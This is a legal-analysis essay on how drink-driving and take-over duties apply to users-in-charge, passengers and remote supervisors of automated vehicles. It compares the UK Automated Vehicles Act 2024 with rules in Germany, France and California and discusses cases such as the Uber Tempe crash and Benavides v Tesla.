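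Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but most of it takes effect only when ministers make regulations. In June 2025 the government said it planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. Even then, nobody can be a user-in-charge until the government authorises a suitable vehicle, because the definition requires one. Until it does, a drunk person at the wheel of an automated car faces the ordinary offences of driving or being in charge of a vehicle while drunk. Section 50 will let ministers change how older traffic laws apply to users-in-charge, so they could make the rules on drink stricter or more lenient without a new Act.

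The British rule is much easier for the police to apply than AB 2502 would have been. An officer who finds a drunk man in the driver's seat of a moving car does not need to work out whether such a feature was engaged, because the law deems the man to have been driving even if it was.

This simple approach ignores how much the automation reduces the danger. A drunk man who lets an authorised car drive him home is probably less dangerous than one who steers it himself, but he faces the same maximum penalty for drink-driving. Treating him more leniently might persuade some drunk people to use the automation instead of steering, but it might also persuade others to set off when they would otherwise have taken a taxi. The immunity in section 47 already gives him a good reason to leave the system on, since he becomes responsible for the driving as soon as he takes the wheel.

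### Passengers in highly automated cars

A Level 4 car does not need anyone inside to supervise it or take over. Its occupant may still choose the destination, start the trip and press a button to stop the car, so a prosecutor could argue that the occupant controls it.

A taxi passenger can do much the same by speaking to the driver, and nobody thinks the passenger is driving. But that is partly because somebody else is, and a self-driving car may have no human driver at all. A court that wanted to find one might treat the person who started the journey as the driver. California's definition of the "operator" of an autonomous vehicle does something similar when the driver's seat is empty. But the state's drunk-driving laws punish people who drive, and *Mercer* distinguishes driving from operating.

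Carson's note on Alabama law, *My Car Is My Designated Driver*, argues for exempting occupants from drunk-driving laws, mainly because their drinking does not affect how the car drives. Those laws exist to keep impaired people from making the decisions that cause crashes, and at Level 4 the system makes those decisions. Punishing occupants could also make the roads more dangerous. Someone who has been drinking and owns such a car has an unusually safe way home, but has less reason to use it if the penalty is the same as for driving drunk.

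A licence requirement is even harder to justify for a person who doesn't have to drive. It would exclude children, blind people and others who would gain most from a car that needs no driver.

Courts deciding whether someone had actual physical control of a vehicle often consider what the person could do rather than what he was doing. Alabama's test could easily cover someone who chooses where the car goes, since it has covered people in towed vehicles, who had much less say over the journey. Florida's standard jury instructions define actual physical control as being in or on a vehicle and having the capability to operate it, whether or not the person is operating it. A person in the driver's seat of a Level 4 car with a working steering wheel appears to meet that definition.

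This view is also sound, because a drunk occupant may intervene wrongly even if the car never needs him to take over. Courts and legislators have to decide how far to trust him to leave the controls alone, as they do with the man in the parked car.

Choosing a destination should not count as control, because it gives a drunk passenger no influence over how the car gets there. If he types in the wrong address, he only ends up on the wrong street. A stop button is a closer case, since stopping suddenly on a fast road could cause a crash. Even so, it does not let him steer or accelerate, and an engineer can design it so that the car first looks for a safe place to pull over. A bus passenger can likewise pull an emergency handle without being in charge of the bus. A steering wheel and pedals that work at any moment are different, because they let a drunk passenger take over the driving.

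Some American legislatures have partly settled the question. Florida's traffic code deems the automated driving system to be the operator while it is engaged, "unless the context otherwise requires", and does not require a licensed human to operate a fully autonomous vehicle. This clearly helps an unlicensed passenger. It is less certain to help a drunk one, because Florida punishes being in actual physical control of a vehicle while drunk, as well as driving one. The rule does not help a driver whose system cannot do the whole driving task, so the man in the Cybertruck could rely on it only if his truck could drive without him.

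A 2017 Texas law instead treated the owner of the driving system as the operator for purposes of traffic law, whether or not the owner was in the vehicle. This works well for a robotaxi company, whose customers are clearly not operators. It is awkward for a private owner who is drunk in the back of his own car, because he may be both passenger and operator.

In Britain, the 2024 Act does not deem a passenger to be driving if the car has an authorised feature that needs no user-in-charge, and he has no driving duties under Part 2 while that feature is engaged. However, if he owns the car and sits within reach of working controls, a prosecutor might charge him with the older offence of being drunk in charge, relying on the presumption about owners in *Watkins*. Unlike a user-in-charge, he could then try to prove the statutory defence that he was not likely to drive. His best evidence would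 be that the car did not need him to drive and that he was asleep in the back.

A legislature could settle most of these cases by asking whether the occupant can take over the driving during the journey. He should be free to drink if he cannot, but if he can, an offence like being drunk in charge, with a defence for people who were unlikely to use the controls, is more appropriate than full liability for drunk driving. A manufacturer could also let the occupant lock the steering wheel and pedals until the journey ends. A drunk owner who chose that setting would have put it out of his power to drive, as Lord Carswell asked of drinkers.

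## The duty to take over when the car asks

A sober, licensed user-in-charge may watch a film while the car drives, but he must take over if the car issues a transition demand, which is a timed request to take control. A driver using driver assistance has a more tiring duty, because he must watch the road throughout and intervene whether or not the car prompts him. The best-known American cases about failure to intervene all concern people who were supposed to be watching, so they are a poor guide to how the law should treat someone who only had to respond to a transition demand.

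### Why the user-in-charge is immune

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission recommended the user-in-charge's immunity in a joint report in 2022, two years before Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act. They relied on research showing that people find it harder to monitor a task than to do it. Once users stop paying attention to the road, they have little ability to respond to an imminent collision. A law that allowed them to look away could not fairly punish them for failing to notice something. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm that responded to the consultation, added that without the immunity users would feel obliged to watch the road for fear of prosecution. That would defeat much of the purpose of a self-driving car.

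The official *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) give another reason, which is that many traffic offences are strict. A driver can be guilty of speeding, for example, without meaning to or knowing that he is. A user-in-charge without immunity could therefore collect penalty points for a speed he did not choose.

The company behind the car takes on much of the responsibility. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which may be the manufacturer or a software developer, to answer for how the vehicle drives. If the car does something that would be an offence for a human driver, regulators can fine the company or suspend the vehicle's authorisation. An insurer compensates the people the car injures, who do not have to prove that anyone was at fault. Convicting a person who was reading a book while the car drove itself would not make the car drive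 better, although some victims will still want a conviction.

France gives drivers a similar immunity, but only if they followed the system's terms of use when they switched it on. The Commissions rejected this condition because manufacturers might write ever longer terms to avoid blame. A user could then have to decide whether the rain was moderate or heavy. The Commissions preferred cars in which the system will not switch on in conditions it cannot handle.

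In Britain, misuse of the feature therefore removes a user-in-charge's immunity only if the feature is engaged somewhere it should not be because he deliberately interfered with the car or knew that somebody else had. The Commissions gave the example of someone who blows a hairdryer on a temperature sensor so that the car does not detect that it is freezing outside. The user-in-charge also remains responsible for unpaid tolls, and for where the car is parked if he chooses to leave it there.

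### The demand, second by second

Suppose a man is watching a film while his car drives itself along a motorway at 70 miles an hour, and the car gives its user ten seconds to take over. According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), he may use the car's built-in screen, which switches off automatically when the car issues a transition demand, but he may not use a mobile phone. Section 47 of the Act protects him while the self-driving feature is engaged.

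At zero seconds the car detects roadworks it cannot handle and issues the demand, which does not yet change who is liable. Under section 7 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, ministers must set requirements designed to ensure that anyone who might legally be a user-in-charge, including people with disabilities, can perceive the demand. The Commissions wanted the signal to include vibration as well as sound and light, because about one person in six has a hearing impairment.

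For the next ten seconds, the car must keep driving itself safely and legally. If it hits a traffic cone in the fifth second, before the man has taken over, he remains immune.

If he takes the wheel in the sixth second, he immediately becomes the driver and is responsible for his own driving. Section 47(3) still protects him from an offence that results from something the car did earlier, such as turning the wrong way into a one-way street. He loses that protection if the offence also results from his own driving falling below the standard reasonably expected of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. The Commissions first proposed to protect him only if a careful and competent driver "could not have avoided the offence". They relaxed the test after a consultee pointed out that someone who looks up to see an imminent collision may do his best and still drive worse than someone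 who had been driving all along.

If he does nothing, the car must alert him again at ten seconds to tell him that the transition period has ended. Section 48(1) removes his immunity for anything that happens from then on. Failing to respond is not in itself an offence, so he commits none if the car then parks safely and legally at the side of the road. But if it stops in a live motorway lane, he may be guilty of stopping there unnecessarily, and perhaps of careless or even dangerous driving.

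So the same sleeping man may commit an offence in one car and not in another, depending on how safely each car can manage without a response from him. The Commissions wanted this flexibility because a failure to respond should become less dangerous as cars improve. But it also means that the Act enforces his readiness only indirectly. If he makes himself unable to answer a demand, for example by falling into a deep sleep, he may face no penalty as long as the car never issues one. The rule for a pilot on stand-by is stricter, since she commits an offence by drinking even if nobody calls her.

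Someone who loses the immunity may not be guilty of everything the car does next. The Commissions intended him to be, but section 49(2) of the Act does not treat him as having caused what the car did by itself. A court would probably have to treat him as a driver who sat in his seat and did nothing. Such a driver is plainly careless, but it is less clear that he would be guilty of speeding if the car went too fast.

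The car must also be able to deal safely with a person who does not take over. The Commissions expected it at least to make a controlled stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. Some people they consulted thought it should always leave the traffic before stopping, but some British motorways have no hard shoulder, so even a human driver cannot always do that. If the car breaches the requirements, for example by swerving into the next lane and hitting a van, section 48(2) restores the man's immunity for that collision. This is fair, because regulators authorised the car on the understanding that it could cope with someone who did not take over.

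### Who must prove what

Under section 51, a defendant who relies on the immunity must prove that he was the user-in-charge at the time and that no transition period had already run out. As in *Sheldrake*, this burden matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced. If the car hits a motorcyclist at about the tenth second and nobody can tell whether the period had ended, the defendant has not proved his immunity. He then has to defend himself as a driver who was not looking at the road.

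A motorist has a lighter burden if he argues that the car dealt badly with his failure to respond. He needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove his claim beyond reasonable doubt. This is sensible because few motorists could prove that software had breached a technical requirement.

But he may not be much better placed to prove when the demand began. The best evidence will be the car's records, which should normally exist because UN Regulation 157, an international standard for cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways, requires the car to record each transition demand. If the records are missing or corrupted, he has only his memory, which may be unreliable because he was watching a film at the time.

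A person who has a heart attack during the transition period has a good moral excuse, but their legal defence may be awkward. In England, losing control because of something external can lead to an acquittal, but the courts classify losing it because of something internal as insanity. The Commissions described two diabetic defendants. One had taken insulin without eating and could plead automatism, meaning that his conduct was involuntary. The other had failed to take his insulin and had to plead insanity. The Commissions recommended a special defence for Scotland, where the law is even less favourable to defendants, but hoped that England would reform the law for all drivers. The Act's sections on the user-in-charge contain no medical defence.

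### Leaving the seat

A user-in-charge who climbs into the back of the car is no longer in position to control it, so he no longer meets the definition. If his duties ended then, he could escape them by making himself unable to answer a demand to take over. Section 49(3) therefore keeps him liable as the driver until somebody else takes over or the feature is disengaged. Similarly, an owner may remain in charge of his parked car while he is at the bar.

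If his wife moves into the driver's seat, she becomes the user-in-charge and his duties end. If she stays where she is, he may be worse off than before he moved. He is still the deemed driver but no longer the user-in-charge, and the immunity normally protects someone who was the user-in-charge at the time. He may also commit the section 53 offence of using a vehicle with nobody in position to control it, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment if the car kills someone.

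The Commissions wanted to punish passengers as well. They imagined several people, possibly drunk, who all sit in the passenger seats because none of them wants to be responsible. Their proposed offence of being carried without a user-in-charge would have applied to anyone who knew, or ought to have known, that the car needed a user-in-charge and did not have one. They included this knowledge requirement to spare children, blind people and passengers who were asleep. Of the 70 respondents to their question about the offence, 44 supported it.

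Parliament left the offence out of the Act and relied instead on the section 53 offence, which also covers anyone who causes or permits somebody else to use a vehicle in that way. The person who switched the feature on would be guilty unless he could prove that he had no reason to know the facts. An owner who let him do it might be guilty too, but a friend who accepted a lift probably would not be, because a person can permit something only if he could forbid it. Leaving the friend out is reasonable because he had no power over the car, although the threat of prosecution might have persuaded the group to take a taxi.

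### How long the car should wait

Under UN Regulation 157, the car must give the person at least ten seconds to respond before it begins to stop. At 70 miles an hour, it travels about 310 metres in that time. The Department for Transport describes ten seconds as a de facto international benchmark, but the British Act sets no figure. It requires only enough time for the user-in-charge to prepare to take control and then take it.

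The Commissions declined to choose a number because they thought the evidence was too uncertain. Some of the people they consulted doubted that anyone could safely take over a moving car without much more than ten seconds' notice. Others wanted a shorter period in an emergency. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested basing the period on what users are typically allowed to do, such as eating, texting or watching a film. This is sensible, because someone looking out of the window will probably need less time than someone absorbed in a film.

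Between December 2025 and March 2026 the Department for Transport asked the public whether there should be a minimum period and how long it should be. It also asked whether the demand should vary with the situation or the user, and whether different makes of car should use a standard design. A standard signal would particularly help someone in a hire car who has never heard its alarm before. GreenFleet's *Call for evidence to shape self-driving vehicle framework* reported that the government planned a further consultation in the second half of 2026.

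Ministers have not decided on training either. The Department asked whether users-in-charge should have special training, what it should teach and how often they should repeat it. A driving test does not show that a person can take over at speed after half an hour of doing something else. The need for training may also grow with time, because people who let the car do most of the driving get less practice.

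Ministers are unlikely to find the answers in the other rules now being written. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles: Statement of Safety Principles Consultation* (2026) sets out draft principles for deciding whether a car can drive itself safely, but leaves it to the wider framework to cover how the car hands control back to a human. A draft UN regulation on automated driving would leave each manufacturer to justify its own transition period.

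Letting the manufacturer decide how long a user has to take over would give it unusual influence over the criminal law. In Britain the user's immunity ends when this transition period does, so a company that designs a car with a shorter period also makes its customers liable sooner. A legal minimum would at least limit this, even if some situations called for more time than the minimum.

### Germany's duty to stay receptive

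Section 1b of Germany's Road Traffic Act (Strassenverkehrsgesetz, or StVG) allows a driver to turn his attention away from the traffic while a highly or fully automated system is driving, but he must remain *wahrnehmungsbereit*, or ready to perceive. He must take over without delay when the system prompts him, or when he recognises, or ought to recognise from "obvious circumstances", that the conditions for using it are no longer met.

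The statute does not define what counts as an obvious circumstance. According to the Commissions, members of Germany's upper house suggested important road signs and bad weather as examples. A driver who is reading may well notice that a thunderstorm has begun, but he is unlikely to notice a road sign, let alone that the car has failed to obey it.

Other countries have tried to be more specific. France requires users to respond to traffic officers and emergency vehicles, which is difficult for people who are deaf or listening to loud music. The SAE standard expects a Level 3 user to react to an evident failure such as a burst tyre. The Commissions pointed out that blown tyres were involved in 612 deaths in the United States in 2019, and that even attentive drivers tend to panic and brake hard when a tyre bursts. They thought the car would usually handle this better than a person who had just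 looked up from a book.

More generally, the Commissions worried that companies could use these rules to blame people for things the car could not do. They concluded that a car should not count as self-driving if it relied on its user to respond to anything outside the car without a transition demand. They compared the user to someone who hears a fire alarm without having been watching it.

The British approach works only if the car can detect when it cannot drive safely. Suppose it fails to detect a flooded road and issues no demand. The man in the seat looks up and sees the water with plenty of time to brake, but goes back to his film. He has probably broken the law in Germany, but in Britain he appears to be immune from any offence arising from how the car then drives, even if it hits somebody.

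This is hard to accept, since he knew of the danger and could easily have prevented it. Parliament could have required him to act on dangers he actually noticed. But such a rule, like the one in *Webster*, would give people a reason not to look up. It might also encourage them to grab the wheel when the car was about to handle the hazard correctly. For the rare person who sees a serious danger and has ample time to stop the car, the German rule is probably still better.

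### People who were supposed to be watching

A prosecutor who accuses someone of failing to supervise driver assistance need only show that a careful driver would have noticed the hazard and dealt with it, whether or not the car asked for help. The length of any warning matters much less, because the person should already have been watching.

One night in March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was the safety driver, paid to watch the road and the car. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her but had never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. It sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact. The board concluded that Vasquez had been looking at her phone and that an attentive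 operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber's oversight of its operators.

Arizona prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. She was at fault because her job was to watch the road during the seconds before the alert. If her only duty had been to answer a transition demand, blaming her would have been absurd, because nobody can take over a car in a fifth of a second.

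In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad, an ordinary motorist, was using his Tesla's Autopilot driver assistance when the car came off a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic. The crash killed Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. A Tesla engineer testified that sensors had detected a hand on the steering wheel, but the car's data showed that nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash. Riad pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to probation. The case shows that a hand on the wheel is weak evidence that a driver is ready to intervene.

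A civil jury can divide the fault, unlike a criminal court, which has to decide whether the driver is guilty. *Benavides v Tesla* arose from a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it with his foot on the accelerator. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent.

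The jury valued the harm at about $129 million, and Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, so the company owed far more than its share of the fault would suggest. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

Tesla had argued that McGee alone was to blame because he had taken his eyes off the road and was pressing the accelerator. These facts strongly support holding him mainly responsible, but a company that sells driver assistance knows that some of its customers will stop paying attention, and it can design the car to discourage inattention or limit where the system works. The jury's division of fault reflects both points better than criminally convicting only the driver could.

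Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove past flares and cones on Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit the back of a parked highway patrol car. KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* (2026) reports that two officers ran clear, while two others inside the car were seriously injured and spent the night in hospital. The driver, a 22-year-old from Sacramento, said he had been asleep with Tesla's Full Self-Driving feature on. Investigators said he was not drunk. Viviani's *Dashcam* (2026) reports that the highway patrol released its dashcam footage to warn other drivers who take chances with driver assistance.

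EconoTimes' *Tesla Driver Said He Was Asleep Before I-80 Crash Injured Two Officers* (2026) notes that reports differed on whether Full Self-Driving was active. The answer could affect Tesla's share of the blame, but it hardly helps the driver, because he was asleep when he should have been either driving the car himself or supervising the feature.

He would have a much better case in Britain if the car had an authorised feature and he were its user-in-charge. The court would ask whether the car had issued a transition demand before it reached the cones and, if so, whether his time to respond had run out. If the car had issued no demand, he would be immune from prosecution for the way it drove into the patrol car, even though he was asleep.

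## People who oversee vehicles from a distance

Some vehicles travel with nobody in the driver's seat, so the people who can intervene work in offices, sometimes in another country. A few of them drive the vehicles remotely, but most only respond to prompts from the automated system, which makes it much harder to say that any one of them is in charge of a vehicle.

### Driving and advising

If a remote driver falls asleep, nobody is driving, so she has to be fit and ready for as long as she has the controls. English courts ask whether a person controls a vehicle's movement and direction in a substantial sense, and a remote driver can do so from a desk. A drunk remote driver is therefore much like any other drunk driver, except that an officer who stops her van can't breathalyse her there.

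A remote assistant can only advise. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that remote staff at Aurora, which runs driverless lorries in the United States, cannot steer, brake or accelerate the vehicles. If nobody answers a lorry's request for help, the lorry should still be able to keep itself safe, for example by pulling off the freeway. An assistant can hardly have a duty to prevent a collision, because she has no means of doing so in time. Her readiness to respond mainly affects how long the lorry waits. Her fitness may matter more, because a drunk assistant may give bad advice, which could be worse than giving none.

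Some remote staff do both jobs. Tesla told the US Senate in a letter that its staff may take direct control of a robotaxi as a last resort, only when it is stationary or barely moving, and may drive it at no more than 10 miles an hour. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, says it has never used remote driving, but it has a tool that lets a specially trained employee prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

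A Tesla employee might therefore spend two minutes of a shift as a driver and the rest as an assistant. An alcohol limit that applied only during those two minutes would do little good, because she could not sober up in time after a request arrived. The limit should cover anyone who may have to drive during the shift, as it does for pilots on stand-by.

Koopman (2026), a safety engineer, thinks the companies make too much of the distinction between remote drivers and remote assistants. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that what matters is whether the robotaxi and its assistant are acceptably safe together. He is right that a company should not escape responsibility by calling its remote staff advisers instead of drivers. But the distinction still matters for the staff, because it would be unfair to blame an assistant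 for failing to brake if she had no way to do so.

### A typical request for help

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, wrote to seven companies about their remote staff. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer revealed at a Senate hearing the next day that some of the company's remote assistants were in the Philippines. Waymo's reply to Markey describes the assistants' work.

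Suppose a removal van is blocking a robotaxi's lane. The automated system sends a request, and software assigns it to an available remote assistant who has passed a test for that type of question. She looks at the scene and suggests a path around the van. The system checks her suggestion against what its sensors currently detect, and can reject it or wait. In one of Waymo's examples, the car delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. After responding, the assistant returns to a pool to wait for a request from another car.

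An answer takes seconds on average, and the system resolves most requests by itself before the answer arrives. Some questions are as simple as whether the car is clean. A more senior team, based entirely in the United States, deals with collisions and talks to the police.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drives over four million miles a week. That is about 43 vehicles for each assistant on duty, and about 340 miles of driving for each hour an assistant works. Roughly half the assistants are in the Philippines.

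The car's ability to refuse advice does not always prevent harm. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report on the seven companies' answers, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A system that requests human help because it cannot reliably identify what is in front of it may also have trouble detecting the human's mistake.

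It would still be hard to convict a drunk remote assistant of being in charge of a vehicle. She has no power over any particular car between requests, and she influences a single car for a few seconds during each one. In England, she could also argue that she was not likely to drive, because she had no way to do so. A duty for assistants to be fit for work would work better if it applied to the whole shift and did not depend on identifying a vehicle.

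### What employers require

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, so each company largely sets its own. All seven companies told Markey that they prohibit their remote staff from working drunk, but their methods of checking differ.

Every three months, Waymo gives 45 per cent of its remote assistants a random drug and alcohol test. If each selection is independent, about 9 per cent of assistants will go a whole year without a test. The tests may deter regular drinkers, but they will rarely catch an assistant who comes to work drunk once. If she works 60 shifts in three months, the chance that a random test falls on that shift is less than one in a hundred.

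Before every shift, May Mobility, a smaller Michigan company, asks its assistants whether they are sober and well rested, and a manager assesses them. These checks rely on honest answers and on what the manager notices. A breath test at the start of each shift would be more reliable than either company's method. It would also be easier to arrange than roadside testing, since the employer knows when and where each assistant starts work.

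The rules on fatigue differ even more. Aurora's staff work 12-hour day or night shifts. May Mobility's staff work shifts of seven and three-quarter hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo encourages tired assistants to log out, and the software then stops sending them requests. Remote assistance has an advantage here because a colleague can take the next request, whereas a tired driver on a motorway has to find somewhere to stop.

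All the companies generally require a driving licence, but Waymo's staff in the Philippines need only a Philippine one. Markey's office objects that they have not passed an American test on the rules of the road, though Waymo says it trains its overseas staff in local road rules. Motional, another robotaxi company, exempts a few assistants who cannot get a licence because of a physical disability. This is sensible, since someone who cannot press a pedal may still be able to judge whether a lane is closed. Assistants need to know the rules of the road much more than they need to be able to handle a car, so a regulator could test that knowledge directly.

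### Britain's licensed operator

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle does not count as travelling autonomously if somebody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A company therefore cannot make an unsafe car qualify as self-driving by paying someone in an office to watch it constantly, and remote staff can help only with problems that do not need immediate intervention.

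A journey that needs no user-in-charge must have a licensed operator, which will usually be a company. The Department for Transport expects operators to detect and respond to problems such as breakdowns, faults in the automated system and passengers in difficulty. Operators will have to show that they are competent, of good repute and financially sound. Regulators will be able to fine an operator or withdraw its licence, and prosecutors will be able to charge it if it misleads regulators about safety.

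Using an empty vehicle without such an operator is covered by the offence of using a vehicle with nobody in position to control it, which the 2024 Act adds to the Road Traffic Act 1988 as section 34B.

Suppose a man sends his empty car home after his contract with an operator has lapsed. He commits the offence even if the car drives perfectly, unless he proves he had no reason to know that the journey lacked oversight. If the car seriously injures someone, the maximum sentence is five years in prison.

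A user-in-charge has to be in the vehicle, but section 34B does not require the person in position to control the vehicle to be there. A remote driver at her controls therefore appears to satisfy the section. A remote assistant who cannot steer or brake does not satisfy it, so the vehicle she assists needs a licensed operator.

Section 34B does not require anyone to be sober. A drunk remote driver could be guilty of drink-driving, but a drunk remote assistant probably commits no driving offence. If everyone on an operator's night shift fell asleep, the passengers could say that they had no way of knowing. It would be better to act against the operator's licence than against the passengers.

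In February 2023, the Law Commission advised the government that a company should need special permission, and eventually a licence under a new Act, to let someone remotely drive a vehicle that is beyond their line of sight and has no safety driver on board. Remote drivers would be responsible for their own driving, but the company, not the driver, would be responsible for problems beyond the driver's control, such as a failed connection or faulty equipment. The Law Commission also recommended a ban on driving vehicles in Britain from abroad, because British authorities would struggle to enforce the law against those drivers.

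This division of responsibility is fair. A remote driver whose screen freezes while the vehicle is moving at 30 miles an hour is in much the same position as a person with half a second to stop a machine. Her employer chose the network and the equipment, and could have made the vehicle stop safely when the connection failed.

The government left the detailed rules open in its call for evidence, which closed in March 2026. It asked what training, health checks, skills tests and vetting remote assistants and remote drivers should undergo, and whether the law should regulate their working hours and conditions. It also asked what should determine how many vehicles one assistant may support at once. The Department for Transport said remote drivers would need at least a valid driving licence, and that health and background checks were likely.

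The call for evidence also asked when remote driving should be allowed during such journeys. A remote driver might move a broken-down vehicle a few metres to the side of the road at low speed, or routinely drive a lorry from a depot through a town to the motorway, where its automated system can take over. Driving the lorry needs much more skill, so it would be reasonable to set stricter health checks and shorter hours for people who do it.

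### Germany and France

Germany has separate rules for people who drive remotely and people who supervise autonomous vehicles. The transport ministry's regulation on remote driving, *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesministerium für Verkehr, 2025), took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires at the end of November 2030.

Under the regulation, a remote driver is legally the vehicle's driver for as long as she is controlling it or has to control it, so she is still its driver if she leaves her desk while it is moving. The regulation contains no alcohol offence, but Germany's ordinary drink-driving offences cover remote drivers because they apply to anyone who drives a vehicle.

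A remote driver must be at least 21, work for the vehicle's keeper and have held a suitable licence for three years. She must also meet the health standards for drivers who carry passengers, hear adequately and be able to read her screens. Her training must cover cybersickness, the nausea some people feel when watching simulated or transmitted movement. She may drive only one vehicle at a time, must follow the rules on driving and rest times, and must be in Germany while she drives.

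The vehicle's keeper must check regularly that the remote driver drives safely, and must not use a driver who no longer meets the requirements. The regulation therefore imposes fitness duties on both the keeper and the driver. It makes sense to hold the employer responsible too, because an employer can check a medical certificate or a training record more easily than the police can.

The regulation also limits delay. The time from camera to screen, added to the time from the driver's controls to the vehicle, should not exceed 0.2 seconds. If it does, the system must calculate a lower speed at which the vehicle travels no further during the delay than it would have done in 0.2 seconds:

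adjusted speed = current speed × 0.2 ÷ delay in seconds

At 50 kilometres an hour, a vehicle travels 2.78 metres during a delay of 0.2 seconds. If the delay rises to 0.25 seconds, the remote driver has to slow to 40 kilometres an hour to keep to the same distance. This is a readiness rule for the equipment, because even a sober and attentive driver is not ready if she is watching what happened half a second ago.

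Germany's Road Traffic Act has had separate rules for autonomous vehicles since 2021. Section 1d (as published by the Gewerbeaufsicht Baden-Württemberg, a state inspectorate) covers vehicles that can drive without a driver in a defined operating area. Each vehicle must have a *Technische Aufsicht*, or technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate it and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle constantly. If the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it stops and proposes a manoeuvre for the supervisor to approve. The vehicle must refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger people.

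The technical supervisor has a duty to intervene as well as the power to do so. She must assess a proposed manoeuvre when the vehicle signals for a decision, and deactivate the vehicle without delay when it signals that she should. If it has stopped in a safe state, she must contact any passengers. A 2022 regulation, the AFGBV, sets out the qualifications she needs, including technical training. The vehicle's keeper must make sure somebody carries out the supervisor's tasks.

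Germany's drink-driving offences probably do not apply to a technical supervisor, because she does not drive. She could still be guilty of negligently injuring someone if a decision she made while drunk caused a crash. There is good reason to treat her less strictly than a remote driver, because the vehicle is usually stationary when she decides and can reject a dangerous manoeuvre. But the school bus case suggests that the vehicle will sometimes fail to reject one, so a sobriety rule for her working hours would still be worthwhile.

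France defines the role by what the person may do, not by whether she is driving. Under its 2021 rules for automated road transport systems, a remote intervention is an action by an authorised person outside the vehicle. She may switch the system on or off, tell it to perform, change or interrupt a manoeuvre, approve a manoeuvre it proposes, or change its route or stops. Requiring authorisation lets the authorities set conditions for all these people before they start work, but changing a vehicle's stops plainly requires less fitness than interrupting a manoeuvre in traffic.

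### California

California adopted new rules on autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. A California State Assembly (2026) background paper calls them the most significant update since the state first allowed driverless testing in 2018. The rules set licensing and training requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants, and some provisions take effect later than others (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

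California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of the rules, made the same distinction between driving and advising. But it let an assistant give a vehicle new goals or prompt it to reach a safe stop, so some assistants can do more than advise.

The draft required companies to tell the state the average and maximum communication delay between their vehicles and their remote staff, and how they had tested their vehicles' ability to handle it. Unlike Germany's regulation, the draft's definitions and safety requirements set no limit on the delay. Having no limit is reasonable for remote assistants, whose advice can usually wait, but remote drivers need one.

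The rules require a company to answer a call from police, firefighters or paramedics within 30 seconds. If emergency officials close an area, the company must direct its vehicles to leave within two minutes. A company with sober, well-trained staff could still breach these strict duties by employing too few people.

When an autonomous vehicle commits a traffic violation, the police can send its manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". According to Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, the police have had this power since 1 July 2026, and manufacturers have 72 hours to respond. The state can also restrict a company's fleet size, speed or area of operation.

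California's drunk-driving law would probably apply to a drunk remote driver, because she would be moving a vehicle by choice, but probably not to a drunk remote assistant, because the automated system would be physically controlling the vehicle. Even if it did, California would have great difficulty prosecuting an assistant in the Philippines. The state can restrict the company's permit without finding her, and the company can then dismiss her or improve its checks.

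### How many vehicles one person may oversee

Germany limits a remote driver to one vehicle at a time because she has to watch the road throughout. An assistant can safely support many vehicles if they rarely need her, so a fixed limit for assistants would be somewhat arbitrary. How busy she is depends on three numbers:

workload = number of vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × hours per request

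If each assistant has 43 vehicles, as at Waymo, and each vehicle makes one request every two hours that takes her a minute, she is busy about 36 per cent of the time. If every vehicle starts sending four requests an hour, she receives almost three hours of work every hour. The queue grows until the requests slow down, more staff arrive or the company takes vehicles off the road. The rates are invented because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles ask for help.

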